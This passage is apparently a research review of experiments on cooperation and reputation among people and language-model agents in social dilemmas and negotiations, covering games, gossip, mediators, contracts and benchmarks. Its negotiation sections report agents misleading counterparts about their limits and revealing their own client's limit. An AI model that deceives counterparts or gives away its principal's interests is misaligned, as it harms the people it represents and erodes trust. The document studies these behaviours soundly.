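Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no drop in cooperation when one member of a group was presented as an AI. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one scripted player, which the instructions described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token contributed returned 0.375 to every member, so contributing raised the group's total but left the contributor with less.

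People's contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between groups with an AI-labelled member and groups with a human-labelled one, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more after rounds in which the others gave more, whatever the label. It also made little difference whether the scripted player always gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing.

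This is consistent with the experiments with pairs, because participants saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had given. They also could not take advantage of the AI without taking from two people as well, since each token they withheld reduced every other member's earnings by the same amount. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might return if people could identify the AI's contributions. They also cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found a penalty in groups where participants believed that all their partners were machines. In that study, letting members punish one another made people cooperate more with machines, but the penalty disappeared only when members could also reward one another.

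### Fair agents and agents that always cooperate

The AI partners in the studies so far followed scripts. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with the partner before each choice. The model was given one of three personas. A selfish agent pursued its own gain, a cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and a fair agent balanced the two interests while leaning slightly towards its own.

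When students knew they were dealing with machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with one another. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents, which is easy to explain as self-defence. But they also cooperated less with cooperative agents, even though they rated these as more trustworthy than human partners and these agents kept every promise to cooperate, while fair agents sometimes broke theirs.

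Distrust alone should not have made the agents that never broke a promise do worse than the fair ones. Students seem to have taken advantage of them, much as people did with the programmed pacifist in 1965. However, Wang and colleagues did not ask students to predict what their own partner would do, so they could not tell whether any particular defection came from distrust or opportunism. The personas also changed what the agents wrote, and fair agents reached more agreements to cooperate than the others. The experiment therefore does not show that defecting occasionally makes people treat an agent better.

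### Where distrust still matters

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) describes a review by March that compared more than 90 experiments with computer players. March found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present and can often exploit them. This fits the view that people defect to take advantage, but selfish play alone doesn't show what they expected the computer players to do.

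Domingos and colleagues found some distrust of artificial agents in an experiment. They put three people and three agents in a group that had to collect enough money to avoid a probable loss. Participants were not told which members were agents. They assumed that the agents contributed less than the humans, even though the researchers had picked agents from groups that had met their target.

Real language models may provoke distrust or dislike too. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made decisions that reduced payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, in which players normally gain by matching each other's choices, so people probably weren't trying to take advantage of the AI in that game.

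Knowing that a partner is a bot can reduce cooperation even in repeated play. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied both whether the partner was a human or a bot and which of these participants believed it to be. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

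The penalty is therefore most likely when someone deals one-to-one with a partner they know is a machine and can profit from its cooperation. It was weak or absent when defecting brought no gain, when the AI contributed to a group of people and couldn't be identified, and when a language model acted fairly but not selflessly. The penalty also differed between Japan and the United States.

These experiments varied the AI's label, description, gender, strategy or persona, but none varied its reputation by showing people different records of its past conduct. Wang and colleagues came closest, since students could learn over ten rounds what kind of agent they kept meeting, but each new partner came without a history. The American results show that many people exploit an AI they expect to cooperate. This work did not test whether a long record of cooperation would make them more likely to do so,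 or whether a record of retaliating against defectors would protect the AI.

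## How do language models treat partners whose record they can see?

The AI partners in those experiments had no history for people to read. Tewolde and colleagues had language models play one another and, in some conditions, showed each model what its partner had recently done to others. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They told every model to maximise its own total points, and labelled the actions A0 and A1 so that words like "cooperate" could not influence its choice.

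The models played four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a public goods game, three players each had 1 point to keep or put into a pot, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earned that price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

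In the repetition condition, the same players met in every round. In the two reputation conditions, players met new partners each round and could see those partners' last three rounds. In one of these two conditions, they could also see rounds played by their partners' own earlier partners. In all three conditions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Two further conditions offered the players a mediator or a contract.

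The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Tewolde and colleagues published the averages, and the other columns show their payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round, no record** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
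| **Simple reputation record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Fuller reputation record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A visible record made models cooperate more than they did with no record, but much less than when they kept meeting the same partner. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices. The high scores in the trust game show only that first players often invested, because the two players together earn 20 points if the first one invests and 8 if not, whatever the second one does. A score of 0.67 means that first players invested about two thirds of the time, and some of them may have got nothing back.

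Five of the six models nearly always defected when there was only one round and no record. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Cooperating lowered its average score in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.72 points, below the 1 point that mutual defection would have given it. Claude averaged 1.28.

### Why did models cooperate less with recent cooperators?

In the reputation conditions, models cooperated most with partners that had no history yet, less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round, and least with partners that had just defected. Against this last group, they defected 80 to 100% of the time. This ordering is what one would expect if a good record attracted exploitation.

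However, partners lack a history only in the first round, so the comparison is also between the first round and all later ones. By the second round, a model may have met a defector and become warier of everyone. It may also have defected itself, which its new partner can see. A model that has recently defected has good reason to expect retaliation, even from a partner that has always cooperated, so if it defects again, it may be doing so to protect itself.

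Another result suggests that cooperation fell after the first round. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, scores with the simple record were 0.54 at a 70% chance, 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%. They found this counterintuitive, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. But their scoring method gives early rounds more weight when the game is likely to end soon. The first round counts for 30% of the score in the shortest games and about 10% in the longest. If the models always cooperated in the first round and 26% of the time afterwards, whatever the chance of another round, they would score 0.48, 0.41 and 0.33, close to the real results. The 26% is invented, but the example shows that a drop after the first round could produce both findings without any opportunism.

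The models' written reasoning fits distrust somewhat better than opportunism. In the reputation conditions, the second model used to classify this reasoning found uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of cases, far more than in the other conditions. It almost never found a wish to beat the partner, and it found no reciprocity in these conditions, even though the models defected heavily against recent defectors. They may have defected because they expected those partners to defect again.

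This evidence is limited because none of the fifteen categories covered exploiting a partner expected to cooperate. The second model would probably have classified such reasoning as pursuing the agent's own points, one of the most common categories, and it could have classified defensive defection the same way.

Models may also have used the record badly. The fuller record contained everything in the simple one but led to less cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may handle long histories poorly. But a longer record keeps each defection visible for longer, so even an agent that read it perfectly might punish more.

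Distrust is therefore the more likely explanation, though the experiment can't rule out opportunism. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to randomly give partners clean or empty records in the same round and keep the model's own record the same.

Some models lost by cooperating early. In the first round of the public goods game, all the models except the two versions of Gemini kept their point at least half the time. With the fuller record, the Gemini versions averaged 0.95 and 0.99 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point they would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.15. The models other than Gemini gained at its expense, but this does not show that they targeted Gemini because of its record, since keeping a point reduces both other players' payoffs equally.

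### Why doesn't the theory predict these results?

Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can sustain cooperation among entirely selfish players if future rounds are likely enough. Their proof for the fuller record uses the rule of standing, under which a player can refuse a bad partner without becoming bad itself. Players need an unlimited history to follow this rule, because a refusal may have been justified by something that happened long ago.

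The models saw only three rounds, for which Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result. Players can follow a rule of cooperating when the visible records contain only cooperation and defecting otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that breaks this rule by defecting gains 1 point immediately and loses at least 1 point in each of the next three rounds. With an 80% chance of each further round, the expected loss is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points, so defecting lowers the agent's expected score if everyone else follows the rule.

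The rule cannot handle a mistake. The record of a defector's victim also contains a defection, so later partners defect against the victim too, and defection spreads. The weaker result also allows threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a model that expects everyone else to defect does best by defecting too. Six different models with no way to agree on a rule could easily settle on defection. The theorem covers contracts and mediators as well as reputation, yet scores under these mechanisms ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is weak evidence of how often models will reach it.

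### Why did mediators and contracts work better?

A mediator can protect a cooperative agent without requiring the agent to judge anyone's character. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and defects for a player if only that player delegates. No one can exploit a player who delegates, and delegating never earns less than choosing for oneself.

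A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does, so an agent no longer needs to know whether its partner has a good record.

Tewolde and colleagues let the models design these arrangements and vote on which to use. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even after the vote, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts.

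Models could still take advantage of a generous partner under a contract. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts. Claude's results varied greatly between the three runs, so the exact size of its loss is uncertain.

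Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned most. Scores rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators and contracts, because the less cooperative models lost users. The simulation didn't cover the reputation conditions, so it can't show whether good records would become more useful as users changed models.

### Can gossip do what a record of moves could not?

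Zhu and colleagues found that agents cooperated much more when they could write about one another. In their donation game, only the recipient saw whether the donor had given anything. The recipient then posted a public message of up to 150 words about the donor, in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. Later donors could read all the messages, along with notes on their own experience. The prompt described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

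The table shows how often donors gave when the agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning** | 0% | 94% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
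| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |

The last three models' results with gossip varied widely across five runs. Judging by the published scores, each agent also had only four chances to give, so the experiment shows that gossip can start cooperation but not that cooperation would last for hundreds of rounds.

Agents also played a version in which both sides chose at once, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek with reasoning again cooperated every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 23% of the time. Cooperation may have been harder for the weaker model in this version because each player has reason to worry about what the other will do in the same round, whereas a donor does not.

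Zhu and colleagues argue that models with strong reasoning cooperate when cooperation benefits them in the long run. When agents knew which round would be the last, the models they classed as reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Reasoning models also responded more to changes in the value of future points. Earlier studies had found that reasoning made models less cooperative, and these results suggest that the effect depends on the game. The division between the two kinds of model isn't clean, since Zhu and colleagues counted Qwen3-235B as a reasoning model although the version they used answers without a separate thinking mode.

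The agents mostly withheld help from defectors. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted messages, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents defected every time, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and learned to discount the false ones. Reasoning models usually criticised defectors openly, while chat models tended to describe events neutrally.

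Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0 and the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Some models still did worse even after being told that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Later donors can learn from a written message both that an agent refused to help and that the writer disapproved.

In these experiments, a good reputation brought help. Refusing a well-regarded recipient was likely to become public, so an opportunist stood to lose more than it gained. None of the experiments included an agent known to help everyone, including defectors, so they do not show whether others would have treated such an agent worse than one that retaliated.

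### What happens when partners are visibly generous or selfish?

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, came closer to this question with partners that followed fixed rules. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 units, an equal share of 20 each, and if the pool fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everything the players had left. All players could see what everyone had contributed so far, but no reputations carried over from earlier games.

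In some games, a single model played with five scripted players who either all contributed nothing or all gave the maximum every time. In both cases, the model would have earned most by contributing nothing, because it could not reach the target alone and generous partners would reach it without help. The table shows the average number of units each model gave in a game.

| Model | With selfish partners | With generous partners |
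|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Claude gave about twice as much to the generous group as to the selfish one, as a conditional cooperator would. GPT-5.6 Luna gave more to the selfish group and very little to the generous one. That looks more opportunistic, but it didn't hurt the scripted partners, since their contributions were fixed and the group would still reach its target. Luna may also have given more to selfish partners in the early rounds to help the group reach the target while that still seemed possible.

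A similar pattern appeared when models played each other. Grok tended to contribute far more than its share, and most of the other models gave less as more copies of Grok joined the group. In a group with five copies of Grok, Luna gave 10.5 units, about half an equal share, and it held back from the beginning. Claude and Gemini also gave less than an equal share, mainly because they stopped once the pool reached the target. Luna's behaviour is the clearest sign here of a model relying on generous partners to contribute. But Huynh and colleagues did not randomise Grok's opening contributions, so they can't be sure that its generosity caused the others to give less.

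Some apparent exploitation seems to have been a reaction to the round number, not an attempt to take advantage of reliable partners. When the group needed one more round of equal shares to reach its target, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in the last round 92% of the time. Groups of five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although Gemini never failed when it played only with copies of itself. But when Qwen played with its own copies, it skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't.

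A failure to adapt can also look like cooperation. In groups of players all running the same model, every model except Luna contributed even when there was no risk of a catastrophe and contributions were wasted. The original prompt told players that the group "must" reach the target but gave them no personal goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Neutral wording alone had made much less difference.

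Claude, Gemini and Luna also usually answered correctly when asked separately which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's motives from what it writes.

The experiment's results on competition are less encouraging than those of Tewolde and colleagues. Within any one group, the player who contributes less earns more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen3-235B spread, and groups facing a 90% risk reached the target 47% of the time. With models chosen at random, they would have reached it 76% of the time. In a population of 30, Gemini's steady equal contributions prevailed at moderate and high risk. Whether a reliable contributor survives can therefore depend on how many agents are competing.

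### Why do the studies disagree?

Each agent in *CoopEval* had to interpret its partner's list of moves on its own. The fuller record gave it some of the information it needed to tell a justified refusal from an unprovoked one. In the gossip experiment, everyone could read the same verdict. This contrast fits the suggestion by Hilbe and colleagues that discussion could sustain norms that fail when opinions are private.

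The populations also differed. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models in the reputation conditions, while Zhu and colleagues mostly tested one model at a time. Copies of one model are more likely to interpret a complaint the same way and to expect the same response from each other. The gossip experiment also gave future points more weight, with a point in the next round worth 0.99 of a point now, compared with 0.8 in *CoopEval*. No study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

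*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an earlier study of reputation among language models, had other limitations. It used a donation game in which each model played only with copies of itself. Each agent saw its partner's last action and the last actions of earlier partners. Zhu and colleagues point out that the game had a fixed end, so perfectly selfish agents would never have given anything. Any cooperation must have come from something other than self-interest, such as a habit of being helpful.

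*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) introduced a reputation system called RepuNet. It draws on older research in which players can drop bad partners as well as refuse to help them, so cooperators end up dealing mostly with one another. A good record gives an agent access to better partners. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it is hard to tell whether purely selfish agents would have developed the same cooperation.

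Language models may also judge defectors more gently than they treat them in play. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) analyses games with several players and finds that the stable cooperative norms share a rule of helping only if everyone in the group has a good reputation. Current language models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations, and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, models almost always defected against recent defectors. A model that avoids a defector to protect itself may still rate that defector leniently, which would leave the next partner exposed.

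These findings may not apply to newer models, since all the models in *CoopEval* and the gossip experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues, which found earlier models more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Yet most of the models in *CoopEval* defected whenever they had only one round to play. Huynh and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but only on how they responded to conduct within a single game.

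*SODE* (2026) describes a more direct test of how a model responds to a stranger's reputation. The model plays a single round with a partner whose public score and short history are high, medium or low, and the test compares how often it cooperates with each. Using a single round removes direct retaliation and the gradual decline that complicates the results in *CoopEval*. Adding partners with no score would show whether a good record is worse than none, and adding partners known to retaliate would show whether that reputation protects them.

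## Do AI negotiators take advantage of a counterpart known to concede?

In a one-round dilemma, a model can exploit a cooperative partner just by defecting. But to exploit a soft counterpart in a negotiation, it has to learn that the other side tends to concede, change its tactics in response, and get a better deal as a result. A model might notice that a supplier always concedes and still open with a moderate offer, or it might open with a demanding one and then concede as quickly as it would have anyway.

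None of the following studies gave an AI negotiator information about its counterpart's reputation for softness or toughness and then measured how the negotiator's tactics changed. But they provide evidence on each of the three steps separately.

### Learning what a counterpart is like

Sarker and colleagues' experiment with a hidden saboteur provides the most detail on the first step. Each run had 20 games of up to 15 rounds. A deal covered five issues and passed if four of the five parties accepted it. The main version had two hard bargainers and two general agents, and a second version had one hard bargainer and three general agents. The general agents were satisfied with any deal that beat their minimum and kept their main priorities.

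The agents carried only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each counterpart from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of keeping these scores. The first was the beta formula. In the second, agents followed a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party's vote had caused a deal to fail and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the third, agents chose their own criteria.

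By the fifth game of the main version, agents ranked the saboteur below every honest party in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever method they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most accurate with its own criteria (about 98%) and least accurate with the rubric (74 to 77%). xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was most accurate with the rubric (95 to 97%) and least accurate with its own criteria (75 to 89%). The beta score stayed above 89% with both models, so it was the safest choice for an unfamiliar one.

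These figures show that agents could spot a party that blocks deals, but not whether they could tell an honest party that concedes easily from an honest one that bargains hard. The scores probably reflected some of that difference, since Gemini often distrusted honest hard bargainers when it used the rubric. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave 73 to 77% of the weight to two of them, consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise. A party that concedes easily would therefore tend to score well, but so would one that is only predictable.

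Models can also work out what a counterpart wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. By the middle, buyers with a list identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with over 70% accuracy. Agents without a list did better than chance from the conversation alone.

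### Why didn't accurate trust lead to more agreements?

Every game in the saboteur experiment had at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur. In the main version, Gemini agents without trust scores reached agreement in only 47% of games, and Grok agents in 41.5%. Giving the agents trust scores without advice on how to use them did not significantly raise either figure.

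Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with a given set of scores, if it had the best possible instructions for using them, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, so they measured a lower bound. They took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice, gave them to new Grok agents, and added instructions on using them when proposing and voting. These are the agreement rates in the version with one hard bargainer, where Grok agents without scores agreed 45.5% of the time:

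| Scoring method | Scores without advice | The same scores with advice | Scores formed and used with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta formula** | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| **Rubric** | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| **Agents' own criteria** | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Explaining in the prompt how to use the same scores raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The advice worked less well when the scores carried no real information, as Grok reached agreement in 49% of games when every score was fixed at 0.5 and in 55.5% when the scores were random. In the main version, however, advice on using the scores added only 3.5 to 8 points, which was not significant. Gemini barely changed its behaviour with advice in either version, although it identified the saboteur very accurately.

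The saboteur could not block a deal alone, so it needed one honest party to reject the deal too. In around 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main version with trust scores, a hard bargainer had turned down an offer that every honest party could have accepted. The figure for Grok was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in fewer than 1% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

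### How do agents change their tactics?

Trust scores alone did not produce more agreements, but they did affect votes. When an offer beat their minimum, agents were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted. Rejecting an acceptable offer from a distrusted party looks defensive. One agent, for example, suspected that such an offer was a lure and not the best the proposer could do.

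Agents held out less against high-scoring parties, the opposite of what we would expect if they treated willingness to compromise as a weakness. This is only weak evidence against exploitation, because most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur. One agent did hold out against a highly trusted proposer because it thought the other parties could concede more. That reasoning is opportunistic, but the agent held out despite the proposer's high score rather than because of it.

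In the car sale, sellers used their knowledge of buyers mainly to please them. When a seller mentioned in its reasoning something the buyer wanted, it tended to offer it. Buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. Agents that made concessions usually gained nothing on their own priorities in return. When only one side had a list, that side tended to make the concessions that got the least in return.

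Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%.

Models were slightly more deceptive when they knew a counterpart's limit. In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and the experimenters varied whether each agent knew the other's reservation value, or limit. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful agents were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies through 2 for withholding information without lying to 4 for complete openness. Across the five models tested, the published scores average 1.14 for agents that knew their counterpart's limit and 1.43 for agents that did not. The counterpart did not know the agent's limit in either case, so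 the difference suggests that agents misled more when they knew how far the other side could go. This looks opportunistic, but the difference is small, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the models it rated.

Some models hardly adjusted to bargaining strength. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale against copies of themselves. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then created six scenarios by changing how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six, while GPT-4.1-nano's never fell below $233,800. With o4-mini, sellers got $235,000 in a weak position and only $226,300 in a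 strong one. If these models cannot adjust to an explicit difference in strength, they are unlikely to make good use of a vaguer reputation for conceding, although newer and larger models may do better.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a much stronger response to publicly known patience. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts, with prompts that stated how quickly delay reduced the value of money for each side. Among the factors the experiment varied, these stated levels of patience explained 90% of the variation in how agents divided the gains. Opponents may have exploited impatient agents by waiting, but impatient agents may also have settled sooner without any extra pressure.

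### Did knowing the other side's limit lead to a better deal?

Economic theory predicts that an agent that knows the other side's reservation value, and keeps its own secret, will take most of the gain by making an offer just good enough to accept and refusing to change it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in negotiations of up to six rounds, where both agents submitted prices at the same time and nearly always reached a deal. The table shows the share of the total gain that each agent got when its counterpart did not know its limit.

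| Model | Seller who did not know the buyer's limit | Seller who knew it | Buyer who did not know the seller's limit | Buyer who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

In all ten comparisons, agents got a smaller share when they learned their counterpart's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious demand and the informed side conceded towards it. An agent that knows both limits can work out a fair price and may aim for it, while its uninformed opponent keeps asking for more. The informed agents also made misleading claims, but these did not earn them a better price.

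Information also failed to help sellers in the car sale. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale from 0 (the deal at which an agent would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be chance. These negotiations also ended without a deal more often (22%, compared with 13%). When only the buyer knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.016, well within the margin of error.

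Opening offers mattered more than knowledge of the counterpart in both experiments. Final car prices were much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. An agent that always opened aggressively might therefore do well against these models without knowing anything about them.

### What would a counterpart that used the information gain?

A scripted opponent can show how much an agent would lose if the other side used what the agent revealed. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark in which agents negotiate refunds, bills, second-hand sales and similar matters for a simulated client against a counterparty that follows fixed rules. If the agent reveals the worst deal its client would accept, the counterparty offers exactly that and refuses to improve it. If the agent reveals a weakness such as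 a deadline, the counterparty concedes at most half of the gain it could have.

Liu scored each deal on a scale from 0 (the client's limit) to 1 (the best result a faithful agent could get). A simple program that shared useful evidence, such as receipts, but kept its client's limit secret averaged 0.70. When the same program added one sentence stating the limit, its average fell to 0.00.

Language models also did worse with the same sentence. Liu ran two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, through the same scenarios with and without it. When both runs reached a deal and the model had not revealed the limit on its own, adding the sentence lowered the model's result by about 0.3 points. Both models also reached fewer deals overall with the sentence.

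Many models reveal their client's limit without being forced to. Across 17 openly available models, this happened in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one billing dispute, the counterparty offered a $140 credit. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for $165 but added that its client needed at least $145, and it got $145.

Liu describes the script as harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, so these losses are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But an agent can also reveal its limit through the pattern of its concessions, which the benchmark does not measure. A record of past deals could reveal it too. If a buyer has settled at $3 with ten suppliers after first refusing to go above $2, an eleventh who sees that record has little reason to ask for less than $3.

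Refusing to concede worked badly too. When a program never moved from its opening demand, the counterparty walked away in 97% of scenarios, and the program averaged only 0.02. The earlier suggestion that a buyer should publish firm budget rules also needs a qualification. An opponent like Liu's will offer exactly the published limit, so the limit protects the buyer only if it is stricter than the worst deal she would really accept.

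### Can an agent gain without targeting soft opponents?

A soft agent can lose even when its opponent has learned nothing about it. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs.

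Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more per deal. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, warm agents earned more overall because the extra deals outweighed the poorer terms. This resembles the findings on agreeable people, who also seem to lose most when price is the only issue.

The competition does not show that anyone exploited the warm agents. They may have given away more without being pressed, or other agents may have noticed their friendliness and pressed harder. The warm agents also left a better impression on their counterparts, which might have helped them in later negotiations.

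Differences in ability can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded the belongings of employees in San Francisco for a week. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, agents running on the stronger Opus model earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than those on the weaker Haiku model. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $22 across 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works* reports that the agents' starting instructions had little effect on sales or prices. This suggests that the stronger agents gained more from skill than from orders to bargain hard, but the evidence comes from a small pilot in which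 colleagues traded inexpensive things.

Liang and Xu measured the effect of ability more systematically, over 9,840 negotiations. They compared the models with a game-theoretic benchmark in which both sides bargain rationally and learn from each other's offers. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took almost three rounds on average instead of the 1.25 that rational bargainers would need. If delay reduces the gains as much as the prompts specified, the extra rounds wasted 21 to 34% of the possible gains. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. An owner can prevent such losses by having ordinary software check every contract before the agent signs.

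Yet the more capable model did not always get the larger share. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, Qwen kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. When Qwen models negotiated with each other, buyers got 70%, compared with 50% for Gemini models and 40% for OpenAI models. Qwen's tendency to accept less as a seller may also explain some of the concessions in the car sale, since Cosentino and colleagues' main results there come from a Qwen model. If these differences persist, the name of an agent's model could work as a reputation, because a buyer who learned that a supplier used Qwen would have reason to demand a lower price.

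### Would a record of conceding make models more aggressive?

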